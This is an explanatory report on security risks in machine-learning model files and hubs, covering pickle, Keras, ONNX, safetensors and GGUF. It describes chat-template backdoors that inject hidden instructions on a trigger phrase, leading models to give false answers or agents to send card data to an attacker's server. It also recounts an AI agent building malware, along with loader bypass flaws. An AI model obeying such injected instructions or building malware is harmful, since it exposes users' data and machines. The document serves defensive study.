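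TensorFlow's developers do not count any of this as a vulnerability. They accept security reports only for uses that their policy describes as safe, and running a stranger's model is not one of them. Keras's developers offered a safe mode, so several ways around it are listed in vulnerability databases. Counting such entries would make Keras look more dangerous than TensorFlow, but only because TensorFlow's developers never promised protection.

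Keras can also inherit the problem through `TFSMLayer`, a layer type that uses a SavedModel as part of a Keras model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), Keras 3.13.0 loaded the SavedModel from whatever path the `.keras` file gave, even with `safe_mode` on, and an attacker's operations in it then ran at inference. *Lifecycle-Aware* seems to have found the same weakness while studying harmless models that used the layer, but Keras's developers already knew about it when they received the report.

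It is hard to tell how often attackers use these techniques. The same team monitored 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face as they loaded and found 23 malicious ones, about three in every ten thousand. Some ran system commands, and others gave an outsider control of the machine. But the team left out SavedModels and monitored only the loading, so it would have missed a graph whose malicious operations run only when the model receives its first input.

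### ONNX and XGBoost have less to abuse

ONNX is a format for moving models between libraries. Like SavedModel, it stores a computation graph in a compact binary encoding called protocol buffers, but the ONNX standard defines only a limited set of operations for calculating with arrays. None of them opens a file specified in the model or connects to a network. When a developer converts a scikit-learn model to ONNX, the new file keeps the calculation but not the original Python object. scikit-learn's developers call ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving their models, though many kinds of scikit-learn model cannot be converted, and they recommend the format only for inference.

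Researchers disagree about ONNX. Casey and colleagues list it among the formats open to code injection, but Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution unlikely. The disagreement is about two features that extend the basic format.

Developers can define custom operators when the standard ones don't suffice. The ONNX file then contains the operator's name, but the code is in a separate compiled library, which the user has to obtain and register with the program that runs the model. A user who takes that library from the model's publisher has installed the publisher's software and should treat it as such. Without the library, the file fails to load.

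ONNX can also keep large arrays in separate files, and the main file gives the path to each. A malicious path could lead out of the model's folder to a private document, which the loader would read as if it were weights. The `onnx` Python package allowed such paths until version 1.13.0, and its developers later blocked a way around the fix. This flaw exposes a file's contents if the attacker can see what the model does with them, but it doesn't run code.

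Digregorio and colleagues are right about an ONNX file opened by itself in an up-to-date program. Casey and colleagues' classification makes sense for a download that includes a library of custom operators. Putting plain ONNX in the same class as pickle would be misleading, because any pickle file can name `exec` and an unrestricted loader will call it.

An ONNX graph can still do harm through the calculation it defines. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) describes ShadowLogic, a technique that hides a backdoor in a model's computation graph. Such a backdoor can change the model's answers using only ordinary arithmetic and comparisons, which every useful graph format must permit.

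XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, has an even smaller vocabulary. A tree is a series of questions such as "is input 3 below 0.5?" Each answer leads to another question or to a final number. XGBoost's JSON file records which input each question concerns, the value to compare it with and where each answer leads. The file also contains a few names, such as that of the prediction type, but the loader only uses them to choose among options built into XGBoost, not to import modules.

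The JSON file omits some settings needed to continue training, such as the maximum depth of a tree. A developer can record these separately or save the whole object with pickle, which XGBoost's documentation recommends for some kinds of distributed work. Using pickle brings back the danger that the JSON file avoids.

### It depends on what the file can reach

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the more a format can express, the more an attacker can do with it, whether it stores its contents as text or in binary. For example, Keras and XGBoost both use JSON, but a Keras configuration can specify Python classes and functions to load, while an XGBoost file can only describe trees. SavedModel and ONNX both store graphs as protocol buffers, but only SavedModel's standard operations include writing files.

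The danger of a file format depends mainly on whether a file can reach anything outside the calculation, such as a function on the user's machine, a folder or a network connection. ONNX has operators for loops and conditions, so its graphs can express long and intricate calculations. The pickle machine has neither, but it is far more dangerous because it can call functions on the user's machine.

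Safety depends as much on the loader as on the format. PyTorch's restricted loader accepts pickle files but blocks most of what the format allows. An `.h5` file with a malicious Lambda layer runs the layer's code in Keras 3.11.2, but the same file should fail to load in 3.11.3 with `safe_mode` on.

| Format | Encoding | What a file can ask for | When this takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch file, unrestricted loader | Pickle | Any function on the machine | Loading |
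| PyTorch file, `weights_only` on | Pickle | Functions on PyTorch's allowlist | Loading |
| `.keras`, `safe_mode` on | JSON, with weights in a separate file | Keras's own layers and custom ones the user has registered | Loading, or inference in the `TFSMLayer` flaw |
| `.keras` or `.h5`, `safe_mode` off | JSON, inside a ZIP or binary file | Also any Python code in a Lambda layer | Loading |
| `.skops` | JSON, in a ZIP archive | Trusted types and those the user approves | Loading |
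| SavedModel | Protocol buffers | TensorFlow operations, including file and network access | Mainly inference |
| ONNX | Protocol buffers | Standard operators, custom ones the user has installed, and arrays in other files | Loading for the arrays, inference for the operators |
| XGBoost model file | JSON or its binary equivalent | Decision trees and built-in options | Inference |

The entries describe what the developers intend, but the flaws in Keras, Skops and PyTorch show that a loader does not always work that way. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in Keras and Skops, but they did not examine the loaders of ONNX or XGBoost in the same way. The case for those two formats therefore rests on their design, and a bug in the code that reads them could still let a malformed file corrupt memory.

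By the same principle, Google's remark that models are code fairly describes a TensorFlow graph or a Keras model that may include any Python function. It fits an XGBoost file less well, unless any list of thresholds, such as a tax table, counts as code.

As with PyTorch's arrays, even bare values can cause damage in a carelessly written program. TensorFlow's developers give the example of a checkpoint containing a text value that the user's own program turns into a file path. Whoever wrote the checkpoint can then choose which file the program reads or overwrites.

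## What else can run when a program fetches a model by name?

Most people who use a published model give a library the model's name, and the library fetches the required files from a hub. In Transformers, a single call to `from_pretrained` with a repository's name is enough to get a working model. That call can do more than download weights, because the library works with the whole repository, and some repositories contain Python files that it can run.

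### What `from_pretrained` does

Suppose the developer of the small layer publishes a version that doubles its outputs, so that the inputs 1, 2 and 3 give 15 and 16 instead of 7.5 and 8. No library has this exact layer, so the developer has to supply its code. The repository contains three files.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `config.json` | The settings (three inputs, two outputs) and an entry called `auto_map` |
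| `modeling_small.py` | Python code that defines the doubling layer |
| `model.safetensors` | The six weights and two biases, with their names and shapes |

When a user calls `from_pretrained` with the repository's name, the library goes through four steps:

1. It downloads `config.json` and reads the settings.
2. It works out which class to build. For a well-known architecture, the class is already in the library. For this layer it isn't, and `auto_map` gives a location instead: the file `modeling_small.py` and the name of a class in it.
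3. If the user has permitted remote code, the library downloads the Python file and imports it. Otherwise it stops with an error message.
4. It creates the layer, reads the eight numbers and puts them in place.

The repository's own code first runs in step 3. Python runs the code in a file when importing it, so if the developer had added a line that prints "Hello" below the layer's definition, the word would appear at this step, before the library had read any weights. A user who had correctly found only eight numbers in `model.safetensors` would still see "Hello".

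Users give permission through an option called `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, by Siddiq and colleagues, explains that when the option is on, the Python files run with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. Some people wrongly think it only lets the library read metadata. PyTorch Hub, a smaller collection of models, has a similar option named `trust_repo`, and neither option puts the code in a sandbox.

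Sometimes even a model's settings come as code. DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, includes a file, `configuration_deepseek.py`, that defines the class holding its settings. Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1 as their example, with a short program that loads the model and sends it the prompt "Who are you?" The program must name the model and set `trust_remote_code=True`, but nothing else in it indicates that it will download and run somebody else's Python.

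Publishers ship Python files like this when no library supports their architecture yet. Developers often ask a library's maintainers to adopt the code for a new architecture. Once the library includes it, users can load such a model without trusting its publisher's Python, though they still have to trust the library.

### How many repositories contain such code

Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom code on five hubs.

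| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The team reports a total of about 45,000 repositories with custom code, although the rows add up to 46,097. On the three large general hubs, roughly 2 to 5% of repositories have code that may run when a user loads the model.

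The count is a high estimate. A repository on those hubs qualified if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a file whose name suggests custom code, such as `hubconf.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`, even if it didn't need that file. The team found that loading could reach 67,009 of 128,487 Python files. The count probably also includes some models more than once. More than half of OpenCSG's repositories with custom code appeared in August 2024, and the team attributes this to a new feature for copying repositories from other hubs.

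On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. One research team links that peak to two major releases, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The link is based on timing, and it is weak for Qwen 3 because that model came out on 29 April, when the month was almost over.

These figures are weak evidence of how often people run remote code. A user who leaves the option off can still load the great majority of repositories on Hugging Face, but the exceptions include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1.

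The team also ran several programs that look for security problems in source code. They raised tens of thousands of alerts, but most were minor:

- Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. About 78% of its alerts there concerned `assert`, a statement that stops a program when an assumption turns out to be false. Another tenth concerned passwords written into the code. Some of those are probably false alarms, since "token" can mean a secret key in ordinary software and a piece of text in a language model.
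- CodeQL flagged 5.2%. More than 98% of its alerts warned that an attacker might learn a secret by timing how long a comparison takes, which matters for a login server but rarely for code that builds a neural network.
- YARA, which looks for the signatures of known malware and other files, matched something in 7%. Most of the matches were for a file format used in 3D design.
- Semgrep flagged 4.6%, and its alerts are the most relevant here. They mainly concern code that uses pickle or calls `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

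Semgrep's results mean that a repository's Python code may itself open a pickle unsafely. This is more likely careless than malicious, and none of the alerts show that anyone published a repository to attack its users.

The team also tried four scanners for malicious files, including ClamAV and PickleScan, and none flagged anything in the code that loading can reach. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these scanners mainly examine model files and not the Python files next to them. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic scanning of uploads. It also gives some organisations a verified badge, which confirms who runs the account but not that anyone has reviewed the code. OpenMMLab's maintainers review contributions before accepting them, which is practical for 16 repositories but would hardly be practical for two million.

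### Code that ran after the user had refused it

A user who leaves `trust_remote_code` off expects no code from the repository to run. In 2026 this expectation turned out to be wrong in several cases.

Three of the flaws were in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Its loader fetched a model in two requests. The first brought the configuration, which the loader checked for custom code. The second brought the other files, and the loader then built the model, importing any Python file this process led it to. The news site The Hacker News reports that Gal Zaban and Ido Shani of the security company Zafran noticed that the loader checked for custom code only at the first request. Any code the check missed would run later without the user's permission.

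| Flaw | Severity out of 10 | How code escaped the check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The loader ran a file named `None.py`, which the check did not look for |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The attacker changed the configuration between the two requests |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | Three related variants, including one that affected copies already on the user's disk |

The first flaw came from how the loader built a file name. Users of Diffusers can choose a custom pipeline, a Python file that controls how the parts of a model work together. If a user chose none, the loader still turned the empty setting into a file name. Python writes an empty value as `None`, so the loader looked for `None.py`, and an attacker only had to put a file with that name in the repository. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, this flaw worked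 even when the user had not asked for a custom pipeline, although The Hacker News describes the flaws as a danger to people who load custom pipelines.

The second flaw required good timing. Zafran measured the gap between the requests at about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on users who had not downloaded the model before. An attacker targeting one person would nearly always miss. The owner of a popular repository would have a better chance by briefly switching to a malicious configuration and back. If 100,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, evenly spread over the day, that would be slightly more than one person per second. Each switch would then catch 0.35 people on average, so three or four switches would probably catch somebody. Afterwards, the repository would look normal to anyone who didn't check its history.

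Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026 and published its research on 27 July. Hugging Face released the fix on 1 May in Diffusers 0.38.0, so users of earlier versions should update. The new version runs the check when it imports a Python file, which is a better place for it because the loader has to go through that step however it found the file.

Transformers had a flaw with a similar result, CVE-2026-4372. A field in a model's configuration could name an outside repository, and loading the model could then run code from that repository even when the user had refused remote code. The attack worked if the user had also installed `kernels`, a package that fetches fast low-level routines from the hub. Reading every Python file in the model's own repository would not have ruled out the attack, because the code was in the outside repository. Zafran says it also found a flaw in Transformers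 similar to those in Diffusers, and that Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged it.

Zafran blames a version of the belief that weights are inert. It compares its findings with a July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems through software that processes datasets. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Zafran thinks people in both cases treated the contents of AI repositories as passive data, when some of those contents can become code.

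### Settings that name a function

Malicious code can also run when the repository contains no Python file that the user could refuse to run. In January 2026 Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, described three libraries that called any function named in a model's settings. They were NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building many kinds of model; Salesforce's Uni2TS, which makes forecasts from series of measurements; and FlexTok, from Apple and a Swiss university, which processes images.

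All three used `instantiate`, a function from a configuration library called Hydra. It reads a name and some arguments from the settings, finds whatever has that name and calls it. For the small layer, the settings could look roughly like this:

| Part of the settings | Ordinary model | Malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| Name to call | `torch.nn.Linear` | `builtins.exec` |
| Arguments | Three inputs, two outputs | A Python program, written as text |

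Hydra builds a linear layer when given the ordinary settings but runs the program when given the malicious ones. The libraries' developers used `instantiate` to build their own classes and appear to have overlooked that it accepts any function. Keras's developers had a similar problem with the names in their configuration files.

There could be nothing wrong with the weights themselves. Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors files, and the instructions for Hydra were in the text that accompanied the weights.

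| Library | Where an attacker could put the function's name | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo (CVE-2025-23304) | A settings file packed into the same archive as the weights | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS (CVE-2026-22584) | `config.json` | Update of 31 July 2025 |
| FlexTok | `config.json`, or the description inside the weights file | Update of June 2025 |

With FlexTok, the name could even be inside the weights file. The safetensors format lets a developer add text as metadata, which a program that only reads the tensors doesn't need. FlexTok decoded this text and passed it to Hydra. The same file would have been harmless in a program that ignored the metadata, so inspecting the numbers could not have shown whether it was safe to load.

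Hydra's developers responded by adding a warning to the documentation and a list of forbidden functions, which Unit 42 considers easy to bypass. The list contains names such as `builtins.exec`, but Python code can often reach the same function by several routes. For example, `enum.bltns.eval` reaches the built-in `eval` through an unrelated module. Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on the list alone, and as of January 2026 no released version included the list.

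NeMo's fix is more thorough. It first checks that a name begins with the name of an approved package, then imports the object and checks the object itself. The name `nemo.core.classes.common.os.system` passes the first check because it begins like one of NeMo's own, but it leads to Python's function for running system commands. The second check rejects it because that function belongs to a different module.

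NeMo had contained the flaw since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face use its format, but Unit 42 had found no attacks through any of the three libraries by December 2025. Its parent company sells a product that detects such files, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but the libraries' developers accepted the findings and changed their code. Unit 42 also counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face rely on, of which almost 50 use Hydra in some way. Those that use Hydra aren't necessarily vulnerable, because a library can use it without passing it anything from a stranger's file. The count still gives an idea of how much software besides the well-known loaders reads what comes with a model.

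### Repositories made to steal

Attackers have published repositories that use the weights as a pretext. JFrog, another security company, described one such campaign on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which relays JFrog's account, an AI agent called ARTEX built the malware, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person who directed the agent.

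The agent first published a supposed language model named `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. Its `auto_map` entry pointed to Python files that collected passwords and access keys from the user's machine and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository the attacker controlled. A company that monitors its network for connections to unfamiliar addresses might miss this, because machines that download models already connect to Hugging Face.

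The agent had hidden the same code in two pickle files, and it also tried to run commands through the chat template. PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, blocks the pickles. Transformers processes templates in a sandbox that blocks the commands, though some inference servers process them without one. Someone who had current versions of both libraries and had left `trust_remote_code` off would have been safe from all three methods.

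The code ran on the agent's own machine during a test, fourteen seconds after the upload. It copied the agent's OpenAI key, a database password and a list of its tasks to Hugging Face, where JFrog's researchers found them. Five hours later the same account published a second model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, most of which were tests. JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim.

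The model without weights is an extreme case, since there was no weights file to check. But in any repository, checking the weights file, however carefully, reveals nothing about the Python files beside it, so the repository can be harmful even if the weights file is harmless.

The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another attack, which didn't need a loading library. The attackers posted a copy of an OpenAI model that removes personal information from text, with instructions to download the repository and run a script, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems. On Windows, the code installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off would not have helped, because users ran the script themselves.

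The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated that number to make the repository look trustworthy, so it can't be used to estimate how many people ran the script. Researchers at HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script. Five of them had "GGUF" in their names, so a format's name in a repository's title doesn't guarantee that the download contains only files in that format.

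### Reading the code and fixing the version

Someone who needs a model with its own code can read the Python files first. This helps only if the files stay the same, and by default the library fetches the newest version. Siddiq and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over a respected publisher's account and changes the code in a repository that people already trust. To guard against this, users can give `from_pretrained` the identifier of a particular version, which the library fetches every time. Specifying a version should also have defeated the timing attack on Diffusers, since both requests would have been for the same version.

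A local copy can also be unsafe. One variant of the Diffusers flaw affected models loaded from the user's own disk, and the Diffusers maintainers advised people who couldn't update immediately to search such copies for unexpected Python files. An attacker with access to a shared cache could also alter the code there without changing the repository on the hub.

Pinning a model to one version keeps its files the same, but what those files do can still change. The fake privacy filter's `loader.py` fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what it did without touching the repository. A user who reads a file like this has to check whether it downloads more code.

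## Are safetensors and GGUF files inert?

The belief that model files are inert is most nearly true of safetensors. Hugging Face wanted a way to share weights that couldn't run code, and its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls the result "intentionally simple". PyTorch's project page, *Safetensors*, says that loading such a file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". GGUF, the usual format for running language models on personal computers, also stores numbers that the loader only has to find and use. But a GGUF file for a chat model usually also contains a small program that runs every time the model replies.

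### A safetensors file, byte by byte

According to the documentation *Crate safetensors* on docs.rs, a safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The JSON header comes next, followed by the numbers. In the small layer, the six weights and two biases take up 32 bytes, and the whole file takes up 160 bytes.

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | The number 120, which is the length of the header |
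| 9–128 | The header: 118 characters of JSON and two spaces |
| 129–136 | The two biases, 0.5 and −1 |
| 137–160 | The six weights: 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 1 |

The header reads:

`{"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]},"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[8,32]}}`

`F32` stands for a four-byte number, and the offsets count from the end of the header. The library sorts arrays of the same number type by name, so the biases come first, and it adds the two spaces to make the header's length a multiple of eight.

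The header has no place for the name of a function to call. If somebody changed `bias` to `exec`, the loader would return an array called `exec` containing 0.5 and −1. The loader also passes on any metadata as plain text, so the flaw in FlexTok was in how it used that text.

### What the loader checks

The loader's source code, published on docs.rs, reads the header and accepts the file only if all of these are true:

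1. The header is no longer than 100 million bytes and fits inside the file.
2. The header is valid JSON and describes each array in the expected way.
3. The first array starts at position 0, and every other array starts where the one before it ends.
4. Each array's shape and number type match its length. The weights need 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes, and their offsets give 32 − 8 = 24.
5. The last array ends exactly where the file ends. For the small layer, 8 + 120 + 32 = 160.

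A damaged copy with only 20 of the 32 bytes would fail the last check. The loader also stops if the multiplication in the fourth check gives a number too large for the computer to represent. Otherwise, an attacker could choose an enormous shape whose computed size wraps round to a small number, like a car's odometer passing its maximum, and the file would appear consistent.

These checks verify that the arrays are where the header places them. They don't examine the values of the weights, which can contain a backdoor.

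### The 2023 audit

Before making safetensors their default, Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI ordered an outside review from Trail of Bits. Two consultants worked on the review over five days in March 2023 (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*). They made ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity, and rated the library strong on memory safety but weak on arithmetic, data handling and documentation.

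EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* emphasises that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. It also acknowledges that nobody can prove there are no flaws, and two people working for a week could have missed some. The format is so small, though, that they could check more of it in a week than they could of Keras.

In 2023 the safetensors loader did not check that the arrays filled the whole file, so an attacker could append a second file. One program might read the result as a safetensors model and another as a Keras model with different contents. The auditors demonstrated the general technique with their own report, which is both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive containing four such double files. The loader now rejects files with leftover bytes. An attacker could still declare the added bytes as another array,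 but that array would appear in the header.

The loader also lacked a check for oversized multiplications, so an attacker could have made it look for numbers beyond the end of the data. The program would then have crashed, because the library is written in Rust, a programming language that normally stops a program when it reaches outside an array.

Some problems arise only when different programs read the same file. If a header listed `bias` twice, Hugging Face's loader would reject the file, but Dahlgren and colleagues found an independent loader that would accept it. Some JSON software keeps the first of two duplicate entries and some keeps the last, so two programs could load different weights from one file.

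Only one finding involved running arbitrary code, in a script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors. The script opened the old file with the unrestricted pickle loader, so a malicious pickle would run during the conversion, even though the new file would contain only arrays. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation. HiddenLayer later found a weakness in Hugging Face's online conversion service, but not in the format. Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings but continued to allow empty arrays because PyTorch produces them.

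Later reports about safetensors are minor and unconfirmed. *Vulnerability Report*, a page on Hugging Face, claims that a header with more than 100,000 entries can crash a server despite the size limit. The claim seems exaggerated, because 100,000 entries as long as those for the small layer take up about 6 megabytes, which ordinary JSON software reads quickly. *ProtectAI / Huntr PoC Repository Index*, a list of bug reports, mentions a crash and a way to bypass one of the offset checks. Neither page claims that a safetensors file can run code.

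### GGUF and the chat template

A GGUF file has more parts than a safetensors file because people want one download with everything a language model needs except the software to run it.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters "GGUF", a version number, and the number of arrays and metadata entries |
| Metadata | Settings for the architecture, the tokenizer and usually the chat template |
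| Tensor table | The name, shape, number type and position of each array |
| Padding | Filler, so that the weights start at a convenient position |
| Weights | The numbers |

The code for the architecture is in the inference engine, the software that runs the model, such as llama.cpp or Ollama. The engine uses the settings and copies or reads the numbers, much as with safetensors, but it runs the chat template.

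The template turns a conversation into a single text, with special markers that show who wrote each message. Each family of models has its own markers. The template goes through the messages one by one, puts the right markers around each, and then adds the marker that opens the model's reply. It may also insert a list of tools the model can use, or switch a reasoning mode on or off. These steps require loops and conditions, so developers write templates in a small programming language, usually Jinja2.

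Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, notes that engines written in C++ run templates in a restricted environment without Python. A template there can only produce text, and can't open a file or start another program. Models in safetensors and PyTorch formats also have templates, but in a separate file, so a safetensors file can be inert while the model as a whole still comes with a template, which is a program.

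### Hidden instructions in a template

A template that can only produce text can still do harm, because the model reads that text and acts on it. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the attack in July 2025, and two of the company's employees later measured it with researchers from Fujitsu. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered a template by adding fewer than ten lines, which amount to this rule:

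- T′(m) = p + T(m), if the user's latest message contains t
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T is the original template, and T′ is the altered one. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase, t, and a hidden instruction, p. When the conversation contains the trigger, the altered template puts the instruction before everything else, including the instructions of the company running the model. Without the trigger, both templates produce the same text, so someone who tests the model without the phrase will find nothing wrong. The chat window doesn't show the instruction, and the weights are unchanged from the original release.

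The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger, "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers.

| Model | Accuracy with original template, no trigger | Accuracy with altered template and trigger |
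|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

In the two remaining conditions, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent, and a reader who didn't know the subject would have had no reason to doubt them. One model, for example, named Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*.

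The Llama-3.1-70B model, one of the largest, followed the instruction almost every time. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit in this way. They don't claim to have shown the cause, however, and Qwen3-4B did much worse at the attacker's task than some smaller models. In another test, the models were instructed to include a web address chosen by the attacker. They did so in about 90% of cases when the address was to be visible, 81% when it was to be hidden in a comment and 67% when it was to be encoded, but never without the trigger. Three of the models gave similar results in four inference engines, as expected, since every engine has to run the template.

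The consequences are worse when the model can act. The researchers ran a web-shopping agent on an altered Qwen3-14B, with "Card Number" and "CVV" as the trigger because any checkout page contains those words. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the (invented) card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three trials that didn't reach the checkout. Those are small numbers, but larger tests on standard agent tasks gave broadly similar results, with success rates from 19% to 69% on one benchmark. A defence that marks text from emails and web pages as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction didn't come from either.

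The researchers also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners did not flag them. Hugging Face decided in June 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. Users can in principle review a template, because it is readable text. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that compares a template with the original publisher's version, but companies often change templates for good reasons, so a difference alone is weak evidence of tampering. Pillar Security adds that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one, so users should check the downloaded file.

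### A template that could run commands

In 2024, llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, ran templates with the ordinary Jinja2 engine and no sandbox. A template could therefore reach Python's own functions and run commands on the user's machine (CVE-2024-34359). The developers fixed this in version 0.2.72 by restricting what a template can reach.

That repair doesn't stop hidden instructions. The templates Fogel and colleagues altered use only loops, conditions and text, which every engine has to support. A sandbox can keep a template away from the user's files, but it can't check whether a sentence the template adds is deceptive.

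### Malware in GGUF files on Hugging Face

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, published by two accounts.

An account called Mir2k had published two GGUF files that each contained a Windows program after the last array. An inference engine reads only the parts of the file that the tensor table points to, so the extra bytes had no effect on the model, and no engine warned about them. The safetensors loader would have refused such a file. On 26 November the account changed both chat templates to make the model start every answer with a line of PowerShell, a command language for Windows. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, the program could steal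 saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, but merely chatting with the model did not infect anyone.

The other account, timdedid, targeted agents. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the templates of its three models inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with terminal access might do this without asking. Nobody has established what the script did.

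The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, 黃 reports 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them on 29 November. Düzgün calls the downloaders victims in the title of the post, but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Many of the downloaders can't have been victims, because anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November and didn't update it has the hidden program on disk but not the template that prompts the user to run it.

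This is one researcher's report. The news articles repeat it without independently analyzing the files. Hugging Face's removal of the models supports it, but isn't a published confirmation. If the count is right, such files are rare. Fogel and colleagues put the number of repositories with GGUF files at about 180,000 in April 2026, so five would be roughly one in 36,000. But a scan can only find the tricks it was designed to detect, and the template is easy to disguise.

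### Programs hidden in the weights themselves

Bytes after the last array are easy to find, because the tensor table shows where the weights end. An attacker can also hide a program inside the weights by replacing part of the numbers with the program's bytes. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) put 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte image-recognition model, about a fifth of the file, and the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. None of the antivirus engines they tried flagged the model.

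This works because a model's weights rarely need to be exact. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes EvilModel as overwriting entire weights that contribute little. The paper's own method overwrites only the least significant bits of all the weights in a layer. *MalModel* (2024) describes a later version of EvilModel that can keep the first two bytes of each number, which determine most of its value, and replace the other two. In the small layer, this leaves room for 16 bytes of someone else's program. The weight of 3 could rise to at most 3.016, and the first output for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 would be at most 7.56 instead of 7.5.

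The computer treats those 16 bytes as parts of numbers to multiply by, so loading or using the altered layer doesn't run them. To run them, other software has to collect the pieces, put them together and start the result. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of hidden malware, mentions designs in which a certain output from the model triggers the extraction, but a program on the victim's machine still has to watch for that output. Getting that program onto the machine is the hard part, and hiding the rest of the malware in a model mainly helps to get it past a virus scanner. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, as people often do to make a GGUF file smaller, would destroy the hidden bytes.

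Comparing weights to a photograph is accurate here, because a photograph can also contain a dormant program. *MalModel* notes that most earlier research on hiding malware in this way used image and sound files, such as JPEG, PNG and WAV.

### How far the comparison with an image holds

Image files aren't perfectly safe either. In September 2023, Google fixed a memory bug in libwebp (CVE-2023-4863), the library that Chrome and many other programs use to display WebP images. Viewing a malicious image could trigger the bug, and attackers were already exploiting it.

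In early 2024, researchers at Cisco and Databricks reported several bugs of this kind in the code that llama.cpp uses to read GGUF files. In another, made public in 2025 (CVE-2025-53630), sizes in the file could be so large that their total wrapped around to a small number, and the loader could then read or write outside the memory it had reserved. The auditors had found nearly the same mistake in safetensors' Rust code, where it led to a crash. In C++ it can corrupt memory, which sometimes lets an attacker run code. *ProtectAI / Huntr PoC Repository Index* lists three more GGUF reports, including a crash caused by deeply nested lists, but doesn't indicate that anyone has confirmed them.

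A malicious file that exploits a memory bug does nothing once the developers fix the bug. The table separates such dangers from those that come from what a format is meant to do.

| Danger | Where it occurs | What a software update can do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bug in the loader or viewer | Images and GGUF | Remove it |
| Template that reaches Python's functions | llama-cpp-python before version 0.2.72 | Remove it, by adding a sandbox |
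| Template that adds hidden instructions | Chat models in any format | Little, because the models need templates |
| File that names a function to call | Pickle | Limit it, by restricting which functions a file may name |

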